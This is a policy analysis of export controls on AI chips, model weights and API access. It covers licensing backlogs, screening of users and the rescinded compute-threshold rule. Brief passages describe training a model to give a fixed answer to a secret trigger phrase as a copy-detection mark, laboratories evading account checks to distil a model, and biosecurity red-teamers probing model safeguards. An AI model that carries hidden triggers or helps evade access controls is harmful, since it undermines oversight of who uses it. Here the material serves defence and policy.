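End-use notices have worked fastest on chips. On 26 August 2022, BIS sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter that immediately required a licence to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. BIS wanted to address the risk that military users would get the chips. Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of sales that quarter could be affected, and AMD received a similar letter about its own chips. In October, BIS published a rule that put chips of this kind on the control list, so the notices served as a stopgap for about six weeks.

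In April 2025 the bureau used another letter to stop Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to stay within the published limits. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

BIS could act this quickly because two companies designed nearly all the chips it was worried about and knew which models matched the description. Chips are also physical objects, so each sale reduces the seller's stock, creates shipping records and gives the customer a limited number of units.

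Investigators can also identify a chip's maker by taking a device apart. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC cut off the customer that had ordered the chip, and in November the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter telling it to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

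Smugglers still get physical goods past export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The range is so wide because, despite shipping records, little is known about where the chips went.

In late May 2025 BIS also notified the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Cadence, that they needed licences to supply China. Synopsys, another of these suppliers, told staff to halt sales and services there. The bureau withdrew the requirement in early July, after a trade agreement with Beijing. The notices had an immediate effect because customers of these companies depend on updates, technical support and licence keys that expire. A customer with a weights file needs none of these. A developer could try to create the same dependence by encrypting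 the weights so that they run only on secure hardware that it can refuse to unlock, but the buyer would have to accept a model that the seller can switch off.

### How investigators find a transfer that nobody sees

Because customs officers have no routine opportunity to inspect downloads, enforcers rely on audits and digital forensics, as Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI describes. An auditor compares a company's contracts and licences with its server logs. The logs can show which account downloaded a file, when, and from what network address, and recovered emails can show what the staff knew about the customer.

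Audits work best on companies that already know they are exporters. Brockmann points out that compliance depends on the exporter's own control over who can access its data, and a small laboratory that has never heard of the catch-all controls is unlikely to keep records of that access or to be audited.

Tips are the other main source of cases. Campaigners started the FinFisher and Amesys cases, and NASA's questions exposed Soong. Employees often know more than any outsider, as several did at Cadence, but a salesperson on commission has little reason to speak up. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines in export cases.

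Sometimes analysts can trace a product to its exporter by examining a copy, as they did with FinSpy. They could get a copy because the Turkish operators had to put the spyware on other people's phones. But an intelligence service that used a language model to sort intercepted messages would run it on its own machines, probably on a network with no outside connection, so no sample would reach an analyst.

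Developers can make copies of a model easier to recognise by training it to give an unusual, fixed answer to a secret phrase. Anyone who suspects a copy can then test it by entering the phrase. Further training may erase this mark, though, and the test requires being able to send the model a prompt.

### A copied file and an account with a log

The table compares what investigators would have to work with for a chip, a weights file and an API account.

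| | AI chip | Weights file | API account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of delivery | Invoices, shipping and customs documents | The sender's server log, unless someone copied the file to a drive | An entry for each request, if the provider keeps them |
| Sign that the customer passed it on | The chip is missing | None on the customer's premises | Requests from new places or in unusual patterns |
| Evidence of the use | A visit, or a chip found inside a product | Only what the customer wrote or said, unless a copy turns up | The prompts themselves |
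| Remedy after discovery | Stop further sales, sometimes seize the goods | Withhold later versions | Close the account |

An exporter's log of a weights transfer covers only the first recipient. If Cadence had sent the university a weights file in 2015, its records could still have proved that first export, but the university would have needed only one download. The other 58 exports, which each gave Cadence another chance to stop, might never have happened. A penalty ten years later can't recover the model, though it can deter other companies.

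API logs have already helped a developer find misuse. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, apparently to train their own. It identified them partly from patterns across accounts that would have looked ordinary individually. But by then the laboratories had the answers, and their use of so many accounts shows how easily a determined user can get around a check on names.

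The log also belongs to the provider, which may have promised business customers not to store their prompts. An authority that wants the records has to request or subpoena them, and it first needs some reason to suspect the account.

Sending unpublished weights abroad is plainly an export, but it may leave only one log entry as evidence. Using a model through an API can leave thousands, but BIS's published opinions suggest that this is not an export. American exporters must keep records of transactions under the export rules for five years. If API access is not such a transaction, that duty doesn't clearly require a provider to keep its logs.

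## What licensing would cost

A licensing office has to answer every application it receives, including the harmless ones, whereas investigators can choose which exports to look into. The cost of a licence requirement therefore depends mostly on how many people it covers.

### How busy the licensing offices are

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The 2024 average was 60 days, and the statutory benchmark is 90. BIS said a 43-day government shutdown had slowed its reviews. Reviews were much faster in fiscal 2023, when the bureau processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85 per cent of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

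Many exporters describe far longer waits. CSIS surveyed 31 companies between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. More than half reported an average wait of over 180 days, and a third reported an average of over 300. In August 2025, officials told Reuters that the licensing backlog was the worst in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*.

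Two thirds of those companies were in the chip industry, and trade associations distributed the questionnaire, so firms with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Licences for China also take longer than most. But even the firms that didn't count China as a primary market reported a median of 135 days, more than twice the official average.

Part of the gap may come from how BIS calculates its average, which covers only the applications it processed during the year. An application pending since the previous spring doesn't count until BIS decides it. According to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), some companies have had applications pending for one to two years. Most said that similar licences took one to three months before the current administration.

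BIS also has staffing problems. The Commerce Department has lost roughly a fifth of its staff, according to a July letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that Congress's auditors found BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its workload had grown considerably.

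Hiring wouldn't eliminate all of the delay. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to wait at the final stage until the bureau's leaders gave policy guidance. Licence applications for the most capable AI models could easily get stuck there too, since the government has published no criteria for deciding them.

Germany's licensing office, BAFA, issued 5,924 individual dual-use licences in 2024. The federal government told parliament that such licences took an average of 67 working days, or about three months, in 2023 up to mid-November, compared with 41 working days in 2022. The 2023 median was 46 working days, so some very slow cases pulled the average up. The government blamed the delays on extra work from sanctions on Russia and a shortage of skilled staff.

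Britain processes licence applications faster. According to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*, officials made 10,921 decisions on standard individual licences in 2025. In early 2026 they completed 92 per cent of the applications in their newer processing system within 60 working days.

### Screening a billion users

Whether API users need licences is disputed. Suppose a government decided that they do, and told AI companies to screen their users and send suspicious ones for an end-use review. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If its screen flagged one user in 100,000, there would be 12,000 cases, which is 39 per cent of everything BIS processed in 2025 and twice the number of licences Germany issued in 2024. If it flagged one in 10,000, there would be 120,000 cases, about four times the yearly load at BIS and twenty times Germany's.

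A rate of one in 39,000 would double BIS's work. These figures cover one company and a single pass through its users, and new accounts would add to them.

Most of the people flagged would be innocent. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1.2 billion users work for weapons programmes or military intelligence, and that the screen catches 900 of them, which is generous given how hard such people try to hide. If the screen also wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest, reviewers would have to examine about 13 innocent users for each real target. At one in 10,000, they would have to examine about 133.

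The cost depends a great deal on who reviews the accounts. A provider's employees would need 60,000 hours to review 120,000 accounts at half an hour each, or about 35 people working full time for a year. A large AI company could afford that. A licence application takes much more work, because the exporter has to document the customer and the intended use, and several government departments may then review it.

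Few of these cases would reach a licensing office. A provider is unlikely to prepare an application to keep a customer who pays $20 a month when it could close the account. Exporters of ordinary goods make a similar calculation. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* points out that firms mostly apply only when they expect approval, because applying is slow and expensive. The caseload in the government's statistics would therefore look manageable, while thousands of innocent people lost access without any official considering their case.

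The June order was much broader than a screen, because every foreign user needed a licence. If 100,000 of them had applied, BIS would have needed more than three years to process the applications at its 2025 pace.

### Sending weights to known customers

The numbers are much smaller for private transfers of weights. Suppose ten American developers each send unpublished weights to 50 foreign customers a year. If every transfer needed a licence, BIS would receive 500 applications, less than 2 per cent of its load. Even ten times as many would be about 16 per cent. An ordinary catch-all would produce fewer applications, because most customers would not trigger it.

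The table compares the routes. The numbers of customers and staff are assumptions, chosen to show the scale.

| What the government controls | Assumption | Cases | Share of BIS's 2025 applications | Compared with Germany's 2024 licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Screen flags 1 in 100,000 of 1.2 billion users | 12,000 | 39% | 2 times |
| API access | Screen flags 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 393% | 20 times |
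| Private transfers of weights | 10 developers, 50 foreign customers each | 500 | 2% | 8% |
| Private transfers, new licence for each version | Same customers, four versions a year | 2,000 | 7% | 34% |
| Foreign staff with access to weights | 5 laboratories, 500 people each | 2,500 | 8% | 42% |

An open-weight release has no list of recipients to review. If a government could license such a release at all, it would make one decision per model, before publication.

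Each application to export weights would be harder to review than the average one, however. BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, but only 54 of them took place before the goods left, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. An inspector can still find a machine tool on the factory floor after it ships, but a customer can copy a weights file in minutes, so officials would want to examine the customer's security and ownership beforehand. Doing this for all 500 transfers would require about nine times as many pre-shipment checks as BIS carried out that year.

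The average licence review takes 62 days, so a developer that updates its model every three months would spend about two thirds of each cycle waiting. Unless the licence covered later versions, the developer's foreign customers would usually be running an old model. They might prefer a Chinese model that they could download the same day.

### What checking a customer involves

An end-use check has to establish the customer's identity, nationality, owners, and intended use of the model.

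An identity document can establish a person's name and citizenship. But a company that must keep foreigners out has to check every user's documents, because Americans also have to prove their citizenship. Anthropic had no quick way to do this in June and shut the models off worldwide.

Whether a licence is needed can depend on the recipient's citizenship. In an example from Just Security, the same technical information needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may need one for a South African in the United States, and may be prohibited for a Russian in Russia.

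When a business customer such as a hospital or bank connects a model to its own software, the provider may see only that requests come from the company's account, not which employee made them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies affected by the June order to work out which staff, contractors and affiliates could reach the models, and through which tools. It also told them to watch for software that switches automatically to the newest model. For example, a customer-service tool in Ohio could start sending a Mexican colleague's questions to a controlled model without anyone deciding that it should.

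Ownership takes longer to check, because a customer in Singapore may belong to a company in Beijing through several layers of subsidiaries. Declared use is the weakest item on the list, because a customer can truthfully say that it wants a general-purpose model for translation and use it for something else a month later.

Model providers already do some customer screening. The leading American companies block sign-ups from certain countries, including China. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some API customers for government ID before giving them access to its most capable models, and Anthropic barred companies whose majority owners are based in countries it doesn't serve. These measures deter casual users, but the Chinese laboratories that used fraudulent accounts to copy Anthropic's models got past them.

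When a developer transfers weights privately, the same four checks are routine, because its lawyers can ask for ownership records during negotiations, before it sends the file.

### Foreign staff

A licence requirement on weights would also affect laboratories' own staff, because under the deemed export rule a laboratory might need a licence for each foreign employee who can access them. Companies told CSIS that delays for deemed exports were particularly long. An engineer who had to wait six months for access would be of little use to a company that releases a new model every few months.

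Since October 2022, American companies have not needed a licence to release certain advanced chip technology to Chinese nationals working in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. The Commerce Department's inspector general thought BIS could do more to limit the risk this created. In June 2026, Commerce took the opposite approach to AI, with restrictions that at first covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

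Technology control plans would be cheaper than individual licences. Most of their steps, such as restricting and logging access, also protect the weights from theft, so a careful laboratory would want them anyway. A plan doesn't remove a licence requirement unless the government agrees to accept it instead.

### Work that the rules discourage

The clearest evidence of discouraged trade comes from chip companies. More than half of the firms that responded to CSIS said they had lost business or contracts because of delays, a fifth said they were restructuring to avoid items in certain control categories, and some said they had stopped pursuing particular opportunities. These self-reports are consistent with the point about firms that never apply for licenses.

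Small companies probably fare worse. Nearly all the firms in the survey had full-time compliance staff, and several had hired law firms with personal connections to officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) just to find out where an application stood. A start-up with 20 employees can't do that. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. But BIS reported answering 35,516 telephone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, an increase of 4,755.

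Biosecurity testing is the most troubling case because governments want it done. Before releasing a model, American laboratories test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Specialists write prompts about pathogens, try to get around the safeguards and record what the model produces. Many of the best specialists are Canadian, British or European. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that sharing some of these prompts and results with these foreign specialists can be a deemed export.

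A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes laboratories to finish their tests in weeks. A laboratory can delay the release, use only American testers, or take the legal risk. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that some will test less. They think honest testing falls outside the catch-all on US persons, but BIS has not said so.

OpenAI made the same complaint to the White House in October 2025. The company listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorisations covering tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in lighter rules. Bloomfield and colleagues argue plausibly from incentives but don't identify a test that a laboratory cancelled.

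They also point out a benefit, since a developer that may be liable when its model gives a foreigner controlled information has a reason to find out beforehand what the model can reveal.

Most of the rules that cause this trouble cover listed biological information, and BIS already allows transfers of some of it to 43 mostly allied countries without a licence. A catch-all notice covering a whole model could cause more trouble because it would apply to every foreign tester, whatever the test was about, just as the June order applied to the UK's AI Security Institute.

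### Ways to lighten the load

General authorisations cover most of the EU's licensing volume. In 2024 exporters reported 89,388 uses of the EU-wide ones, almost five times the number of individual licences, according to the European Commission. Nearly all these uses fell under one authorisation for ten friendly destinations. Germany introduced five new national authorisations in September 2023 and widened 14 others to free its officials for difficult cases. It adjusted them again in February 2026, according to Luther's *News on export control*.

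These authorisations, however, do little to reduce licensing under catch-all controls. Governments wrote them so that exporters could send listed items to harmless buyers without individual licences, but an unlisted model needs no licence for a harmless buyer anyway. A catch-all applies only when there is already reason to worry about the customer, and the EU's general authorisations exclude exports that the exporter knows are for a prohibited use.

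Exempting allied countries could reduce the licensing burden if a government imposed a requirement as broad as the June order, and BIS could have done so from the start. When it eased defence-related licensing for Australia and Britain, applications for those countries fell by about half in early 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). But an exemption for Canada would also have given access to any intelligence officer with a Canadian account.

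Global licences suit private transfers of weights better than individual ones, though an exporter needs an internal compliance programme to get one. In the European Commission's *Comprehensive data sets related to export controls of dual-use items* (2026), the Netherlands reported 186 global licences worth €32.8 billion in 2024 and 611 individual licences worth €352 million. A developer could apply once for a licence covering a group of named customers and later versions of the same model. BIS can similarly grant multi-year permission for repeated transfers to named recipients.

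German exporters can also ask BAFA for a *Nullbescheid*, an official statement that a particular export needs no licence. In 2023, the government extended the validity of these statements to two years. A *Nullbescheid* would help a developer unsure whether Article 4 covers its sale, though an official still has to study the case.

Approved end users are foreign companies that a government has vetted so that exporters can supply them without a licence each time. BIS had approved some chip factories in China and withdrew the approvals in 2025. Suppliers now need licences to send those factories more equipment, so BIS kept some influence over the factories. If BIS withdrew approval from a company that already held a model's weights, it could only stop the company from getting the next version.

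Lists of named partners, like the one Lutnick attached to his letter of 26 June, work when a model has perhaps a hundred users. But they favour organisations that officials have heard of, and no list could work for a product sold to the general public.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exception for approved organisations that do safety testing. It could be limited to testers from low-risk countries and require staff screening, records and regular audits. This would place little burden on the authorities, because only a small number of organisations do this testing.

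Congress has focused on speed. In April 2026 Gregory Meeks and the Republican Darrell Issa introduced a bill that would direct BIS to decide applications within 90 days and order an audit of its licensing, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The rules already require BIS to resolve an application within 90 days or refer it to the president. Another deadline would change little unless BIS faced some consequence for missing it.

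## Whether a control list would work better

A control list spares the exporter the hardest part of complying with a catch-all, which is finding out what the customer intends to do with the item. Instead, the government has the difficult job of describing the item. The United States has done this once for model weights, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

### The American entry for weights

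BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of any unpublished AI model trained with 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) or more arithmetic operations, such as multiplications.

BIS used computation as a stand-in for ability because models trained with more of it generally perform better. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so a company could tell in advance whether it would need a licence, whereas it could test a model's abilities only after training.

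BIS illustrates the count with a simple network of N weights. Processing one piece of training data takes about 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces takes 6ND. By this rough formula, a model with a trillion weights would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of text, and one with 100 billion weights after about 170 trillion.

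The licence requirement applied to every country, and BIS would presume denial for most of them because one leaked copy could spread anywhere. BIS exempted companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could store the weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, if the storage site was secure enough.

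The security conditions in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online archive's copy of the regulation, included vetted staff, yearly outside audits and separate machines for the weights. Any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months had to be a narrow, well-guarded API. A 200-gigabyte file would leak in that time at about 13 kilobytes a second, so nearly every ordinary network connection would have fallen under this condition.

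BIS put no new restriction on customers' API access, and it exempted foreign staff of American and allied companies. Lutnick's June 2026 order restricted both. The table shows how each kind of control would apply to an American developer's unpublished model above the threshold, assuming BIS has sent no other notice.

| Transfer | Entry 4E091 | Ordinary US catch-alls | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
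| A Canadian hospital uses the model through an API | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| The developer copies the weights to its own data centre in Frankfurt | No licence if the site is secure enough | No licence | Licence |
| A Brazilian hospital group buys the weights | Licence, presumption of denial | No licence | Licence |
| A defence contractor in Myanmar buys the weights as an office assistant | Licence, presumption of denial | No licence | Licence |
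| A Canadian engineer in California handles the weights | No licence | No licence | Licence |

The entry would probably have stopped the sale to Myanmar, which the military catch-all misses. It would probably have stopped the Brazilian sale too, though the only objection to that customer is the chance of a leak.

### Why BIS dropped it

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the department announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the requirements were burdensome and would downgrade dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Most of that criticism fits the rule's limits on chip sales better than its entry for weights, which the announcement didn't mention.

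Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that BIS emphasised the catch-alls in a policy statement on AI chips that it issued the day it announced the rescission. No company ever had to comply with the rule's entry for weights, so the rescission isn't evidence that such an entry fails in practice.

### A threshold that rises with open models

The entry left out published weights. BIS said it knew of no open model that had taken 10^26 operations to train, and judged that the benefits of open models to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for now.

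It also exempted many closed models. A developer needed no licence for a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on common benchmarks. For example, if matching the best published model would take 3×10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2×10^26 could be exported anywhere without a licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a better one was available for free.

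*The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this a ratchet, since each stronger open model releases more closed ones from control. Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones in early 2026, so many closed models would probably have dropped out of the entry within months. Because the strongest open-weight models come from China, Chinese developers would in effect have been setting the American threshold. That is reasonable if the purpose is to deny an adversary something it can't already get, but it makes the control very short-lived.

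The exemption also depended on how many operations were used to train the closed model, not on how capable it was. A model trained inefficiently could have remained controlled even if it was no better than one anybody could download.

### Closed models built on open ones

Many companies start from an open model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS left such a model out of the entry unless the added training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

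If an open model took 1.2×10^26 operations to train and a company adds 3×10^25, the total is 1.5×10^26. The company needs no licence because it added less than a quarter of the total, which is 3.75×10^25. If it adds 5×10^25 instead, the total is 1.7×10^26 and the company has exceeded the limit of a quarter, 4.25×10^25. The entry then covers its model unless a stronger open model has raised the threshold in the meantime.

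The 25 per cent may not refer to the total. BIS wrote that it was a share of the operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry has two notes with that number. One defines operations as all the training from the start, which is the definition used in the sums above. The other concerns the operations needed to match the best published model. If the open model in the example is the best one, and matching it would take the same 1.2×10^26 operations, the limit is 3×10^25. Both readings give the same answers for the two companies above, but a company that added 3.5×10^25 would need a licence only on the second reading.

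The less obvious reading has some support. Any model in the entry has a total of at least 10^26, and a quarter of that is already 2.5×10^25, so if the percentage refers to the total, the fixed figure never has any effect.

The figures caused confusion. BIS's explanation in the same document put the fixed limit at 2×10^25, while WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* gave 10^25 and 10 per cent. The text of the regulation takes precedence, but an exporter who relied on a summary could have used the wrong figures.

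### Why computing thresholds age

A control-list entry with a fixed computing-power threshold goes out of date as developers train bigger models. BIS noted that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing by several multiples each year. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they will be 16 times as large after two years, and an entry written for a few frontier models will cover many ordinary ones.

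Developers also learn to do more with the same computation. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2025 will need only about 10^25 two years later, well under the threshold. The exemption tied to open models helps only with the first problem.

The count also leaves out computation done after training, even though a developer can get better answers from the same weights by letting the model work longer on each question.

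BIS did foresee distillation. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training used unpublished data from another model, its developer had to count the operations that produced the data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations that trained it. A small model trained with 2×10^25 operations, mostly on the answers of a closed model trained with 2×10^26, would therefore have counted as at least 2.2×10^26. But a company that distils a competitor's model rarely knows the competitor's total, and data already posted online didn't count.

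BIS accepted that better measures might appear and said it would consider them. The obvious candidate is a direct test of dangerous abilities, such as the hacking test that the June 2026 executive order called for. But that process is classified, so exporters can't check a model against its threshold.

### The temporary American class

BIS can list an item faster by putting it in a holding class, 0Y521, where Y stands for the letter for the type of item. BIS (2020) used this class for software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, and required a licence for every country except Canada. The Defense and State departments agreed that the software might give a significant military or intelligence advantage. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Geospatial Imagery Software Extended*, the entry covered software for training a neural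 network to do this analysis, which makes it a close precedent for AI.

The class lasts a year unless BIS extends it, and the government has to propose an international control during that time. The government made its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement in time, but BIS explained when it extended the control that the members had not met because of the pandemic. BIS (2022) then added another year, bringing the total to three.

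Using this class for model weights would address several complaints about the June order. BIS would have to publish a description that applied to every developer, other departments would have to agree to it, and the control would lapse unless officials renewed it. But the weights would still be hard to describe. BIS could define the imagery software by its purpose, while a general-purpose model would need a computing threshold or a test of its abilities.

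### National lists and the Wassenaar Arrangement

An EU member state can list an item on its own. Article 9 of the EU regulation lets it require a licence for items outside the common list for reasons of public security or human rights. It must notify the European Commission, which publishes the measure.

Article 10 then lets authorities in the other member states require a licence for the same items by telling an exporter that the items are or may be intended for uses that raise concerns about public security or human rights. Suppose the Netherlands listed the weights of large unpublished models. France could then notify a French developer that its sale to a foreign intelligence service needed a licence, even if the service only wanted to translate captured documents, a use that Article 4 doesn't cover. Combining one state's list with another state's notice may suit general-purpose models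 better than either of the EU's catch-alls.

An entry agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement would apply in more countries, since the EU and many other governments copy its list. But the members, including Russia, decide by consensus, and disagreement since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has blocked most significant additions.

Governments have got around this by adopting similar controls separately. In September 2024, BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items to the US list, in line with controls that US partners had already introduced. The EU made similar additions to its 2025 list. A group of allies could adopt an entry for weights in the same way, but neither this route nor the Wassenaar Arrangement would bind China, which is not a member of the Arrangement.

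### Narrower entries

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI suggests listing specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition. He also suggests adding technical parameters to the software and technology parts of such entries, so that exporters can classify training data and models more easily. A vendor could then check its model against a published description without arguing about whether surveillance was its "main purpose".

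Such an entry should go out of date more slowly than a computing threshold because it describes what a system does. It would cover a vendor that tunes a model to pick out faces at demonstrations, but not an interior ministry that does the tuning itself.

Brockmann's proposal to widen military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users could fill part of that gap, because those controls depend on who the customer is, not on how anyone classifies the model.

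### How the two compare

A list is clearer than a catch-all, though not as clear as it looks. A developer knows roughly how much computation it used but can only guess at a customer's intentions. A notice like Lutnick's is clear only to the company that receives it. The disputes over 25 per cent and Note 2 would have affected a fairly small group of companies, and BIS could have settled them with a page of guidance.

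The catch-all is much faster than a control list, but the law required little of the year that officials spent on the AI Diffusion Rule, since they didn't have to seek public comment first. They spent most of that year working out what to control, which they can postpone by issuing a notice instead.

A list would make evasion harder in one respect. An alias worked for Cadence's Chinese customer, but a worldwide entry would require a licence for any buyer based in Singapore, so a false name there wouldn't help. A buyer would have to pretend that its parent company was in an allied country. But BIS would have to trust the developer's records of how many operations produced a model, because the weights file doesn't show this.

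A list can also extend American control to foreign developers. Under the 2025 rule, American law covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad on advanced chips if those chips were subject to the EAR. A French company selling a large unpublished model to a Brazilian hospital could have needed permission from Washington, with a presumption of denial. The ordinary catch-alls have no such rule for weights. Allies would resent the rule, and Chinese developers would still be free to publish their weights.

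A list entry need not require a licence worldwide, however. The chips in BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres are listed items, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new requirement as an end-use control. BIS could do something similar for weights by creating an entry with no general licence requirement and adding it to the supplement of the military end-use rule. The sale to the contractor in Myanmar would then need a licence, but the sale to the Brazilian hospital would not. Since ordinary customers would be unaffected, BIS could also set the computing threshold far below 10^26, so more efficient training would take longer to make it obsolete.
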